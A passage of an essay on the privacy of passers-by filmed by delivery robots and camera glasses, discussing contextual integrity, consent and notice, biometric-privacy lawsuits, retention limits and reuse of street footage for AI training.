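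That puts more weight on the evaluation, and reasonable people will disagree about how to balance freedom, efficiency and security. Diamantis argues that a test this open favours whoever can afford the better lawyers, usually the company. This seems a good reason not to have judges use the theory as a test, but it is a weaker objection to using the theory to write rules. Nissenbaum notes that a close analysis found the same five parameters in American privacy rules for health and financial information. A legislature could bar delivery companies from sharing pictures of people at clinic entrances without a court order, except with the emergency services. That rule specifies a subject, sender, recipient, type of information and condition, and a judge could apply it without a theory of democracy. Diamantis concedes that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available.

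### Unjust norms

Established norms can also be bad. People may stare at someone leaving an addiction clinic, and shopkeepers may watch that person more closely than other customers. Fiedler argues that a robot should not copy a norm merely because it is widely accepted. Van de Poel (2022) raises a similar worry about the theory's built-in conservatism in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*.

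Nissenbaum's theory starts with a presumption in favour of existing norms, because she thinks they usually reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She admits that critics may call this naïve, since some norms survive only because they suit the powerful. She hopes the theory's evaluation will expose those norms.

This evaluation often never takes place, because the procedure that she and Shvartzshnaider set out accepts any flow that conforms to existing norms without one. Suppose guards at a shopping centre have always followed people who look homeless, and the owner buys a security robot that does the same. The information has the same subject, type and recipient as before, so nobody is likely to flag a breach, yet the robot may follow people all day without getting tired or feeling ashamed. The obvious fix is to evaluate conforming practices too, at least when a machine makes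 them much cheaper or more frequent. This would slow the procedure. It would also open many old customs to challenge, which is an advantage in this example.

### Expectations that follow the cameras

Companies can also change norms. If delivery fleets film every street for ten years, being filmed by them may become normal. Prégent recounts legal scholar Lisa Austin's argument that once a society gets used to public surveillance, contextual integrity can't explain what is wrong with it, because the theory uses existing norms as its benchmark.

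The "reasonable expectation of privacy" test from *Katz* is circular in the same way. Companies and the police do what the law allows, people come to expect it, and the law then protects less, even if no judge decides it should.

Diamantis thinks mistakes in court would speed this up. If a judge wrongly forbids a data practice, the company can alter it slightly and try again, but if the judge wrongly allows it, the practice spreads, people adjust, and the new norm counts against the next person who complains. He calls this a one-way ratchet.

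Part of the problem is that "expect" can refer to a prediction or to an entitlement. Someone may predict that a robot will film her and still think she is entitled not to be filmed. As cameras spread, what people predict has to change, but what they are entitled to does not. A court that asks what people are entitled to expect can avoid the circularity, but it then has to say where the entitlement comes from.

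Unlike Harlan's test, contextual integrity has an answer to that problem. Patients still need to reach a clinic without fear when cameras become common, so the purposes of health care can serve as a fixed standard. But an evaluator who stops once a flow conforms to existing norms will never consider those purposes. An evaluator could also compare a practice with the norms from before the cameras arrived. Choosing the date is a little arbitrary, but less so than letting the companies' own conduct set the standard.

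Whether expectations really collapse in this way is partly an empirical question. In *What Is It About Location?*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2020) studied how people judge the collection of data about their location. They used factorial vignettes, short scenarios whose details researchers vary systematically to estimate how much each detail affects people's ratings. The scenarios varied who collected the data (family, an employer, the FBI, an online company or a data aggregator) and what the collector could learn from it. A national sample rated how acceptable each scenario was.

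*Consumer views on third-party uses of personal location data vary, study shows*, from the Mendoza School of Business, reports that people's expectations did not depend on which technology collected the data. Those who did not want a company to have their location objected equally whether it came from a phone, a Bluetooth signal or social media posts. CPO Magazine reports that the study had 1,500 respondents, who viewed FBI tracking less favourably the longer it went on. Kugler and Strahilevitz, by contrast, found that duration hardly matters. The results may differ because ratings of acceptability pick up differences of degree that a question about violations misses.

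CPO Magazine interprets the answers as showing that people expected more privacy than their devices gave them. By 2020 phones had been recording people's movements for more than a decade, yet expectations had not fallen all the way to match practice, which is some evidence against a rapid decline. But people can easily tell a survey that they expect privacy without acting on it, and most of the respondents presumably kept carrying their phones.

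If people care who learns what, and not which device collected it, separate rules for delivery robots, glasses and license plate readers would rest on a distinction that doesn't matter to them. Two earlier vignette studies by the same pair support this view. Nissenbaum reports that respondents took account of all five parameters, and that they interpreted a description in different ways when it left some of them out. A survey that asks only whether people mind "cameras on delivery robots" will therefore produce answers that are hard to interpret.

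### Whether a robot can make these judgements

So far, a person has judged each flow of information. A robot that runs on a language model could in principle make some of these judgments on the spot, and researchers have tested how well such models judge.

Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark of more than 400 scenarios in over 60 settings, including offices, homes, hospitals and parks. They tested 16 models, counting versions of the same model with different reasoning settings. The models received structured text in place of camera images, with entries such as a count of people at a table. The tests got harder in four stages:

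- Finding the one sensitive object, such as a passport, among clutter. Models found it in 26% to 96% of cases, but they also flagged many harmless objects.
- Choosing the most suitable of three actions as circumstances changed, for example whether to start cleaning during a private meeting. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human raters 59% of the time, and three of the models managed 18%, worse than random guessing.
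- Carrying out a task that clashed with someone's unstated wish. In one scenario the robot perceives a person hiding a surprise gift and then receives an order to move everything. The models' plans disturbed the private item in 71% to 98% of trials.
- Deciding when danger overrides privacy. Models picked the right one of two actions at least 95% of the time.

In the hidden-gift stage, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting respected the secret every time it chose among three actions. When it wrote its own plan for the same kind of task, it violated the secret in 78% of trials. It could recognise the norm when given options but usually did not apply it unprompted. A company that tests its robot with multiple-choice questions could get a very misleading result.

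All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a robot with a current model would do. The benchmark's standard is also narrow, since it came from five PhD-level raters familiar with American norms. The models tended to agree with one another even on questions that divided the raters. A fleet of robots that runs on one model might therefore apply the same answer everywhere to questions on which people differ.

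In *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much larger sample of 450 American adults. They wrote 50 scenes in which a home robot records something private, and asked each person what the robot should do next in three of them. Most wanted the robot to keep only essential data, delete it after a set period, and share it only with people the data directly concerned. For the most sensitive scenes, they wanted the robot to delete everything immediately.

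The researchers then asked ten models from 2025 or earlier the same questions. Six of them chose the more protective answer to every yes-or-no question. This matched about 87% of people's answers, but any program that always chose the protective answer would have scored the same. On questions with several options, agreement ranged from about 36% to 53%. Agreement improved when the researchers showed a model how the same person had answered for another scene. GPT-4o, for instance, went from about 50% to 64%.

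A robot that always chooses the cautious answer will annoy its owner at home, but that crude rule is closer to what bystanders need on a pavement. A delivery robot has no relationship with the people it passes and no use for facts about them, so it hardly matters that the rule ignores their individual preferences.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, propose that embodied agents should learn each person's norms from experience. The agent looks for the way of behaving, or policy, that maximises the expected value of

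Σₜ *γ*ᵗ [ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *λ* · *C*(*s*ₜ, *I*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

At each moment *t*, *s* is the situation, including the five parameters, *a* is the agent's action, and *I* is what the agent has inferred about the person. *R* is the reward for progress on the task, *C* is the privacy cost, *λ* is the weight this person gives to privacy, and *γ* discounts the future. The agent starts without knowing *C* or *λ* and learns them from instructions ("never look at the documents on my desk"), rebukes, and hints such as someone turning the robot away.

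The best feature of the proposal is that its cost includes *I*, so the agent is penalised for concluding that someone has diabetes from an insulin pen and a special diet, even if it never mentions it. Its weakness in public places is that it learns preferences only from the user. The man outside the clinic has four seconds to teach the robot anything, and might do no more than pull up his hood. To learn his preferences properly, the robot would have to recognise him next time, which is worse for him than not learning them. Zhang and colleagues list conflicts between several people as an unsolved problem, with the example of a parent who wants a room monitored and a teenager who does not. Strangers are a harder case because they have no chance to argue their side. A robot could reasonably learn its owner's preferences about the owner's own information and follow fixed rules about everyone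 else's.

### What the agent should do with what it notices

A robot that can describe what it sees needs norms for what it says and remembers, and these norms are easier to test on particular cases.

The woman who ordered lunch asks in the app why it is late. The robot's model could truthfully answer that it stopped for a man coming out of the addiction clinic, but it should answer only that it stopped for a pedestrian. She doesn't need to know about the clinic, and she may be his neighbour. In the benchmark, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 got a similar case wrong when they returned a lost letter in a way that revealed its contents in public.

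A robot can also protect its user's privacy from bystanders by staying silent. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026), a robot tutor gave 40 people rude scripted comments on their Japanese while a stranger or acquaintance sat nearby. It spoke aloud to half of them, and for the rest it looked around, turned away from the bystander and showed the comment on its screen. The second group rated the robot's awareness of privacy at 5.8 out of 7, against 3.4 for the first. They also reported less embarrassment, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance. The robot had to detect the bystander to be discreet, but it processed its pictures locally and needed to know only that somebody else was there.

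**Forgetting.** A woman wearing camera glasses passes the clinic as the man comes out. Her AI assistant keeps a written summary of her day so that she can later ask where she left her umbrella. Two days later he comes to her office for a job interview, and she asks the glasses where she has seen him before. If the summary mentions him, a prospective employer learns that he was at the clinic. The assistant should have kept the umbrella's location and deleted any mention of passers-by. Deleting the video would leave the summary intact, so Zhang and colleagues want agents that can erase their inferences in a way others can verify. She may still remember him herself, and nobody can ask her to forget. A delivery robot can store the fact that people often step out of that doorway without keeping a record of anyone who did.

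An AI assistant in smart glasses should describe a scene but not draw conclusions about a person's health, beliefs or private life. Suppose a woman on a bench opposite a building asks her glasses what the building is, whether anyone is coming out, and then whether the man leaving is a patient. The assistant should answer the first two questions, because a blind wearer would need it to read the sign and mention the man. It should decline the third, even though she can guess, because he may have come to mend the boiler and an answer from a machine may sound more certain than her own guess.

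An assistant should still answer some questions about strangers. If a woman walking home at night asks whether the man behind her is following her, and he has been behind her for three streets, the assistant should tell her how long he has been there. It does not need to name him or guess at his character.

**Reporting danger.** The man comes out of the clinic, sits down against the wall and stops moving, and his lips turn blue. The robot should call an ambulance. The recipient is the emergency service, the information is that a person at this address seems unconscious, and the condition is a threat to life. The alert serves health care, and it does not need to include his face, his name or any mention of earlier visits. Sending it to the police as well might lead other patients to avoid robots when they need help.

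Real scenes are less clear than those in the benchmark, which were meant to have obvious right answers. Suppose a fleet passes 100,000 people a day, one of whom needs an ambulance, and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will then raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one, so someone has to check each alarm before calling an ambulance. The robot could ask the man if he is all right, although Fiedler points out that under current rules, robots in traffic need a special permit to use sound for anything but warnings. Otherwise a remote worker could look for a few seconds over the video link, which was doubtful as routine practice but would help the man here.

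The check also guards against a robot intervening badly. In the benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes noticed a real threat but proposed confronting the person directly when they should have alerted security. Geoffrey Peck's case is a good guide to how footage should be handled afterwards, since the privacy breach came only when the council gave the pictures to the press.

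## Notice and consent for people who only pass by

Most objections to filming the man outside the addiction clinic would disappear if he had agreed to it. Consent can make an otherwise wrong act acceptable, as when a patient lets a surgeon cut her open.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has one of the strictest legal definitions of consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", expressed through a statement or a clear action, and as easy to withdraw as to give. This means people need to know what they are agreeing to, be able to refuse without losing much, and be able to change their minds. The woman who ordered lunch has at least a weak version of all this, since she could have read the terms, cooked for herself or closed her account.

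A person walking past a robot with cameras can't tell by looking at it whether it is recording or who will get the pictures. The company may have published that information. Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice* (2026), for example, discloses that the company's robots record video and audio, that it collects data on pedestrians' movements, and that it trains AI on what the robots gather. But the notice is several thousand words long, and a passerby would have about four seconds to find and read it.

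He could refuse only by staying off the pavement outside the clinic, which would mean giving up his treatment.

To withdraw, a passer-by filmed leaving a clinic would need Serve to find him in its footage. Serve lists privacy rights for residents of several American states but excludes "information collected in public spaces" from them, and it may ask for "enhanced verification" before it answers requests about robot data. European law gives him more rights, but an operator that cannot tell who is in its pictures may still refuse a request for erasure until he helps identify himself. He would probably have to send a photograph and the time he left the clinic, so the company would know more about him than before he asked.

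### Substitutes for consent

One substitute is to treat going outside as consent. Serve comes close to this at the end of its notice, where it tells readers that "as long as you interact with us, you are agreeing" to it. The man may have interacted with the robot by stepping round it, but he went outside to catch a bus. An action expresses consent only if the person means it to or knows that others will take it that way.

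English judges faced a similar problem in the law of battery, which forbids touching people without their consent, although people on a crowded street touch each other all the time. In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), Robert Goff noted that implied consent could explain why jostling is allowed, but he preferred a general exception for contact that is acceptable in ordinary life. His approach suits robots too, because it can allow a robot to detect pedestrians without pretending that they agreed to it. Such an exception would not cover storing the pictures, just as the exception for jostling does not cover picking someone's pocket.

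If a robot carries a notice that it records, a passerby who reads it and does not leave might be consenting to the recording. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people tacitly consent to a government even by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied that, by this reasoning, a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

Silence sometimes counts as consent, and the philosopher A. John Simmons described the conditions. If a chairman proposes meeting on Tuesday and asks for objections, silence is agreement because everyone knows he has asked, has time to answer, and can object easily and with little consequence. A trade fair might meet these conditions if it told visitors about its robots at registration and kept one hall free of them, but a robot on a pavement does not. European data protection authorities' 2020 guidance on video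 devices similarly states that walking into a marked, filmed area is not the clear affirmative act that consent requires.

Opt-out signals would at least give bystanders a way to object. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) describes a prototype that runs on an ordinary phone and blurs a bystander's face before the phone stores or sends the video. The bystander can swipe a hand across their face, wear a small LED that flashes a code, or carry a radio tag. The phone detects the gesture in about 0.16 seconds, but only within three metres. The tag works in any light but takes about two seconds, half of the encounter outside the clinic. The software also checks that each signal comes from near the face it applies to, so that strangers can't change each other's settings.

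The prototype suggests that engineering is not the main obstacle. Signals like these work only if the camera's maker chooses to obey them and the man knows about them and comes prepared. With his face blurred, the recording still includes his coat, the clinic's sign and the time.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked ten researchers in human-computer interaction and ten owners of camera glasses in China to rate twelve privacy tools. None of the owners chose gestures for public places, and one objected that gestures end up "transferring the burden to the victim". The owners rated a system that sends bystanders a request on their phones 5.8 out of 7 for privacy but 2.6 for convenience, since a wearer at a tourist site might have to ask a hundred people before taking one picture.

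Blurring everyone by default, except people who signal that they want to appear, would remove much of the burden on passersby. This would be easy for a delivery company, which has no use for strangers' faces, but harder for someone filming friends. One owner in the study pointed out that her glasses could record only four ten-minute videos per charge, and that live blurring would reduce this further.

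A city can decide for everyone whether to allow robots on its pavements. Chicago's council approved a pilot programme for delivery robots in 2022. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, about 100 robots from Coco Robotics and Serve now operate there, and the programme will end after May 2027 unless the council acts. More than 3,400 people have signed a resident's petition to pause it. Toronto banned pavement robots in 2021, mainly because of the danger to disabled and older pedestrians.

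Unlike the man, a council has time to read the contracts, and it can set conditions on a permit or let it lapse. But the people with the most to lose, such as patients leaving an addiction clinic, are few, and many other residents like having lunch delivered. Some patients come from other towns and have no vote, and local patients can hardly speak at a public meeting without revealing what they want to hide. A permit is therefore better understood as legislation than as consent, and legislators ought to protect people who would be outvoted. Chicago could, for example, bar the robots from recording outside clinics.

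### Where the law requires notice

Article 25-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, in force since September 2023, covers organisations that film people in public places for their work with cameras that are worn, hand-held or mounted on things that move, such as cars and drones. They may film if they have consent or another legal ground. They may also film if they make it clear that they are doing so and the person does not refuse, provided that the filming is reasonable and does not unfairly infringe the person's rights. They must announce the filming with a light, a sound, a sign or something similar. Where that is impractical, as with some drones, they can post a notice on a government website. The law bans filming inside places such as toilets and bathhouses, except in emergencies and similar cases.

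This is close to consent by staying, but it has the advantage that once the man objects, the company can no longer legally rely on his silence. Before the robot takes his picture, he still has to notice it, understand its signal and object to a machine with nobody beside it. The rule also does not cover people who film for themselves, which includes most wearers of camera glasses.

South Korea's privacy regulator has since let some driverless-car and delivery-robot companies train their software on unblurred video, under temporary exemptions with security conditions. It did so because software can better predict where pedestrians will go if it can see where they are looking, which blurring hides.

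The EU has no special rule for mobile cameras, but two judgments of its Court of Justice give some guidance. *Ryneš* (2014) concerned a camera that František Ryneš fixed under the eaves of his home in the Czech Republic after attacks on the house. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. When somebody broke a window, the recording helped police identify two suspects, one of whom complained that Ryneš had filmed him unlawfully.

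EU data protection law exempts "purely personal or household" activity. The EU Court of Justice held that this exemption does not cover a homeowner's camera that constantly records even part of a public space, although protecting his home and family might still justify the filming. By that reasoning, someone whose glasses record continuously in the street probably has the duties of an operator. The exemption normally does cover a tourist who films her holiday to show her family, an example from the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidance.

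*Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (C-422/24), decided in December 2025, is closer to the robot's situation. Stockholm's public transport company had given ticket inspectors body cameras that filmed continuously and soon overwrote the footage unless the inspector pressed a button. Sweden's regulator fined the company, partly for telling passengers too little. The dispute was over whether the company had collected the data from the passengers themselves, in which case it had to inform them at the time, or from another source, in which case it could inform them later or sometimes not at all. The Court held that filming people means collecting data from them, even when they do nothing to supply it, because otherwise operators could watch people without their knowledge. It accepted notice in layers, with the essentials on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to find.

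A delivery company would presumably have to inform pedestrians on the spot. Serve promises something like layered notice in Australia, where it says each robot carries visible notices and a QR code linking to its privacy documents. But while a town can post a sign for a fixed camera at the start of the street, a robot carries its sign with its cameras, so pedestrians may be filmed before they can read it. To scan the code, a pedestrian might have to follow the robot down the street, and it would keep filming them as they did.

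Neither judgment requires the operator to get consent. The usual alternative in EU law is legitimate interest, which allows an operator to use personal data for a lawful interest if it needs the data and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Using camera data to steer around pedestrians easily passes this test. Keeping their faces for a year to train software is much harder to defend, since blurred pictures or paid actors might be enough for most of the training. The man may also object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue, but it first has to work out which pedestrian he was.

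Legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing health data, and in 2022 the Court held that information which reveals such data indirectly can be sensitive too. Footage of a man leaving an addiction clinic may qualify, at least if the operator uses it to work out who is a patient. The law makes an exception for facts that people have "manifestly made public", but according to the 2020 guidance, walking into a camera's view does not show that someone meant to publish facts about their health.

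I expect this approach to serve bystanders better than pretended consent, because the operator has to justify itself whether or not the bystander does anything.

 
Its weakness is that the operator does the weighing itself, and usually nobody checks the result until someone complains.

### Where the law requires consent

Illinois goes further for scans of face or hand geometry. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act refers to "a person's or a customer's" identifier, so the requirement of written notice and consent also protects people who are not customers. A company whose robots scanned pedestrians' faces would need written consent from each of them, which in practice amounts to a ban.

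Two Chicago customers filed proposed class actions over their robot deliveries on 9 October 2026, one against Coco and one against Serve. Mitchell Breidinger had received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot in September 2025, and Barry Schain had received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots, according to Oberoi. TechRadar's *Sidewalk surveillance* reports that both say they had not asked for a robot. They allege that the robots scanned them without notice or consent as they unlocked the lids. They also allege that the companies pass data on for AI training, Coco to OpenAI and Serve to businesses that license its video and LiDAR data.

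Both companies deny breaking the law. Coco says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago, so it had none to share, and calls the lawsuit against it frivolous. Serve says its robots use their sensors to navigate safely and its systems are not designed to identify people or build biometric profiles. Neither case had produced a reported ruling by early December.

Both plaintiffs are customers, but they also allege that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of people on the pavement. Those people would have an easier case on consent, because a company can't argue that they accepted something in an app, as it can with customers. Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Cubs, Wrigley Security Hit With Biometric Privacy Suit* (2025) describes a similar suit over face recognition, brought by a woman who attended two baseball games on other people's tickets.

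Bystanders would have more trouble showing that anyone took a biometric identifier from them. Clayton Zellmer never had a Facebook account, but friends uploaded pictures of him, and Facebook's software turned his face into a string of numbers to check whether it matched a user. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California ruled that the Illinois act protects non-users, but Zellmer still lost because the numbers could not identify him. The law firm Benesch describes a similar ruling for X, whose image-matching codes had not been shown to contain a face scan that could identify anyone.

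Under this reasoning, a company whose robot measures a pedestrian's outline to avoid a collision would probably not be liable, and arguably should not be. A company that kept detailed face measurements could not count on the same result, even if it never attached names to them. Liability can also depend on who holds the data. SDM, a security industry trade magazine, reports that delivery workers lost a lawsuit against a security company over face scans at its customers' homes, partly because they had not alleged that the company itself possessed the data.

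If the Chicago plaintiffs won on the ground that the sensors scan everyone in range, a class of 100,000 pedestrians could claim at least $100 million. The act allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and since 2024 a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company. A ruling that covered only scans made when a customer unlocks the lid would not help pedestrians, and a settlement would set no precedent.

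Even a complete victory would not stop a company from keeping a picture of the man beneath the clinic's sign without asking him, as long as the company did not measure his face. The act does not count photographs as biometric identifiers.

### Whether people notice and understand the signals

Notice depends on people seeing the signal and knowing what it means. The most careful measurement comes from a 2015 laptop experiment, *Somebody's Watching Me?*. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues sat 98 people at computers whose webcams switched on twice, for ten seconds each time, lighting a blue LED beside the lens. The webcams first recorded people while they read, wrote, played a game or watched a video on the screen, and then while they filled in a paper questionnaire in front of it.

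| | During the computer task | During the paper task |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the light without prompting | 28% | 0% |
| Picked it from a list of possible events | 45% | 5% |

Fewer than half of the participants noticed a light directly in front of them during the computer task, and many of those may not have understood it, since 20 of the 44 who picked the light did not also pick "the webcam began recording". When the researchers added symbols that filled the screen, 93% noticed during the computer task and 59% during the paper task. Size helps a great deal, but a robot cannot fill a pedestrian's field of view.

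Pedestrians are probably less likely than these volunteers to notice a recording light, because they are moving and further away, although a robot is a more surprising sight than a laptop. The evidence for smart glasses is thinner. Pixel Envy's *Meta's Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* quotes a *New York Times* reporter who took 200 photographs and videos on trains, on trails and in parks, and saw nobody look at the light. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of research, describes a study in which 15 wearers said that glare, distance and crowds made the light hard to see. The survey points out that the study recorded what wearers believe, not how many bystanders notice the light.

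The largest recent study, by Wang and colleagues, also asked for opinions. It surveyed 232 actual or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 bystanders in China about six scenes, including a street, a hospital and a gym. The researchers first explained to everyone what the recording light was and where to find it, but only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers thought it was sufficient. About four in ten in each group said it was too small, and similar shares worried that strangers would not know what it meant. Sound was the most popular addition among bystanders, at 72%.

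The two groups differed most over control. Bystanders wanted to be asked beforehand and to limit the sharing of recordings significantly more than wearers were willing to allow, and the gap was widest among strangers in a gym. Participants were highly educated and new to the technology, and people often do less than they say they would in surveys. Still, better indicator lights would not resolve a disagreement about who gets to decide. One interviewee asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

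In *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024), a two-week diary study, 15 wearers wanted lights that bystanders would notice but that would not draw attention to themselves. Other wearers want no visible signal at all and set out to hide the light. Meta's glasses do not film when something covers the light, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July 2026 Meta extended this to lights that someone has tampered with or destroyed. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) then revealed that the glasses checked the light only when a recording began, so a wearer could start filming and cover it afterwards. Meta has been rolling out a fix.

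Physical barriers are easier to trust. In *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people in focus groups to invent ways for a home robot to show that its camera, microphone or internet connection was off. They collected 86 ideas, then had 1,720 people online each rate one from a written description. Most scored about equally well, but eight of the ten best physically disabled the sensor. Covering the camera and unplugging the microphone were among the highest rated. Having the robot park its microphone against a pillow scored poorly, presumably because people doubted that it would work.

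The volunteers imagined owning robots and never saw one, so the results apply only loosely to a stranger's robot on a pavement. A delivery robot also cannot cover its cameras while it moves. It could close a shutter while it waits outside a restaurant, and a company that doesn't need microphones could leave them out.

### What notice can do

Notice is useful even when nobody treats it as consent, because it lets some people avoid the camera. Between 52% and 80% of the bystanders in Wang and colleagues' survey said they would avoid it, depending on the scene. A passerby who sees the robot in time can turn away or pull up a hood. Near a clinic, though, a conspicuous warning could persuade a nervous patient to go home, so it would be better to stop recording there than to announce it.

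Notice also makes complaints possible, if people know whom to complain to. Postnikoff's search for whoever was responsible for the airport robots shows how hard that can be to find out. An operator's name and a fleet number in large print would help the man more than a QR code, because he could remember them until he got home. Few people would use them, and no more than 13% of the survey's bystanders said they would complain to the authorities in any one scene. But a regulator needs only a handful of complaints about the same fleet to start asking questions.

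Hardly any pedestrians will read Serve's notice, but a journalist, a council member or a plaintiff's lawyer can read it and check whether the company does what it wrote. That is a reason to publish specific facts, such as how many days the company keeps footage and who receives it, rather than general statements of purpose.

The signal on the machine should be specific. A delivery robot's cameras are on whenever it moves, so a light that showed only this would never change, and people would soon ignore it. A light that came on when the robot stored pictures or sent them to a person would let passersby know when this was happening, and an inspector could compare it with the company's logs.

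A better sign cannot make a bad use of the footage acceptable. A company that sold pictures of patients to employers would wrong those patients even if it announced the practice openly. Signs also fail to inform blind pedestrians, small children and anyone looking the other way. Limiting what the company may keep protects all of them, whether or not they notice the robot.

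## Limits on keeping, reusing and handing over what was seen

A delivery robot has to see a man outside an addiction clinic, but its operator does not have to keep the picture, train software on it or give it to whoever asks. Limits on these later steps protect him even if he never notices the robot, and the simplest is a date by which the picture must be deleted.

### Deleting footage early

Once a company has erased a picture, nobody can steal it, obtain it through a court or search it with later face recognition software. Deletion is also easy to automate. The robot records over its oldest video, and a server program deletes files that reach a set age, which limits how far back anyone can look.

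Operators keep recordings for very different lengths of time. Starship Technologies (2025) deletes recordings from its robots within 30 days and most of what it uploads to its servers after 90, but keeps a small share for longer to maintain maps and do further analysis. Knightscope overwrites the raw video on its security robots within 30 days. It keeps clips linked to detection alerts for the life of the customer's contract, which could be a large exception, because detecting people is a large part of a security robot's job. MOIA's *Privacy Policy on Video Data Recording in the Context of Test Drives*, which covers vehicles that the German company tests with the British firm Wayve, allows the companies to keep street video for up to 15 years, the longest of these periods.

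Several companies set no fixed period for keeping data. Waymo (2026) promises to keep personal information no longer than "reasonably necessary". Serve Robotics lists factors it considers, such as the need to defend legal claims, and Uber keeps street data for as long as it needs them to train self-driving models. These promises are so loose that a company can hardly break them or be caught doing so.

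Legislators can set a limit on how long data is kept. Before 2025, each police agency in Virginia decided how long to keep license plate data. WTVR (2025) found that one sheriff's office kept it for seven days, the Richmond police for 30, and Henrico County for 90 if the camera was on a vehicle. The bill that became the state's law originally set a 30-day limit, which was reduced to 21 days in the final version.

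The table applies these periods to the man at the clinic. As before, he goes once a week, and each time there is a one-in-four chance that a robot records him at the door.

| Footage kept for | Visits covered | Chance of at least one sighting on file | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 21 days | 3 | 58% | 16% |
| 30 days | 4 | 68% | 26% |
| 90 days | 12 | 97% | 84% |

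Shortening the retention limit to 21 days helps a lot if it was 90 days, but only a little if it was 30. Even with a seven-day limit, there is a one-in-four chance that the company holds a picture of this week's visit. Early deletion works well against someone trying to learn his routine, but less well against someone who already knows roughly when he was there.

Virginia's 21-day limit also does not stop police from keeping images they download for an investigation, as Judge Davis noted in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026) on Norfolk's cameras. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, police keep the data until the investigation ends without charges or the case, including any appeals, is over. This is defensible because a defendant may need the evidence as much as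 the prosecutor does. But an investigation can stay open for years, and a deletion program on the camera company's servers can't erase a copy on a detective's computer.

Deletion can hurt bystanders too. A woman whom a robot knocks over may spend six weeks recovering before she talks to a lawyer, and by then the company may have erased the only video of the accident. A robot could automatically save the minute around any collision, hard stop or fall and overwrite the rest, much as the Stockholm ticket inspectors' cameras overwrote everything unless the inspector pressed a button. The law would have to require this, since a company at fault would have a reason to let the video be erased.

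### Reusing street footage to train AI

Under purpose limitation, a company may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Without this rule, a company that filmed a pedestrian to avoid hitting him could use that reason to justify anything it later did with the footage. The GDPR requires companies to state their purposes when they collect data. To decide whether a new use is compatible, they must consider how closely it relates to the original purpose, the setting in which they collected the data, how sensitive the data are, and how the new use could affect people.

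Australian law restricts secondary uses, which probably explains why Serve's addendum for Australia is narrower than its general notice. The general notice lists training AI models, sharing "marketing and analytics data" with third parties and modelling human movement as secondary purposes for what its robots record. The addendum mentions training only for Serve's own navigation, mapping and safety systems, and rules out using the footage to advertise to individuals.

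The main argument for reuse is safety. MOIA and Wayve argue that software trained on pixelated pedestrians could learn to recognise pixelated people and miss real ones. They also say heads and faces help the software detect someone who is half hidden or in the dark, and predict what that person will do next.

Håkon Hukkelås and Frank Lindseth tested part of this claim in 2023 by training detection software on altered images. Crude blurring and masking made the software worse, especially when they covered whole bodies, but replacing faces with realistic artificial ones had very little effect. So the companies are right about pixelation, but they could use artificial faces instead. The experiment did not test predicting a pedestrian's intentions from where they are looking, which was the reason South Korea's regulator gave for allowing unblurred video.

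Rare events are another reason to collect a lot of footage. A child running out from behind a van may appear once in thousands of hours of video, and engineers can't get such scenes on demand. They also rerun old scenes to check that new software has not got worse. But these reasons support recording widely and then keeping the useful clips. Once a program has found the child, the company can delete most of the other hours, including those that show the clinic.

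One argument against reuse is that it can put the footage in the hands of more companies. MOIA discloses in its policy that Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, processes the video for its own purposes. Each extra company is another place the footage can leak from, and the man has heard of none of them. Training on the footage is also hard to undo.

EU regulators have mostly left companies to weigh their own interests against those of the people recorded. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training AI on personal data, subject to the usual balancing test, but warned that a model trained on such data is not automatically anonymous. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. MOIA and Wayve already rely on that ground. If someone on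 the pavement objects, the test driver notes the objection and passes it on but cannot delete anything on the spot, and a driverless car has no driver to take the objection.

South Korea started with a stricter rule. Its privacy act required companies to blur video from mobile cameras before training on it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Delivery Robots to Train With Unaltered Footage, Boosting Autonomous Driving Safety*, so companies needed a temporary exemption to train on unblurred video. In May 2026 a government committee gave one to Neubility, a delivery-robot company, on condition that it never use the video to identify people.

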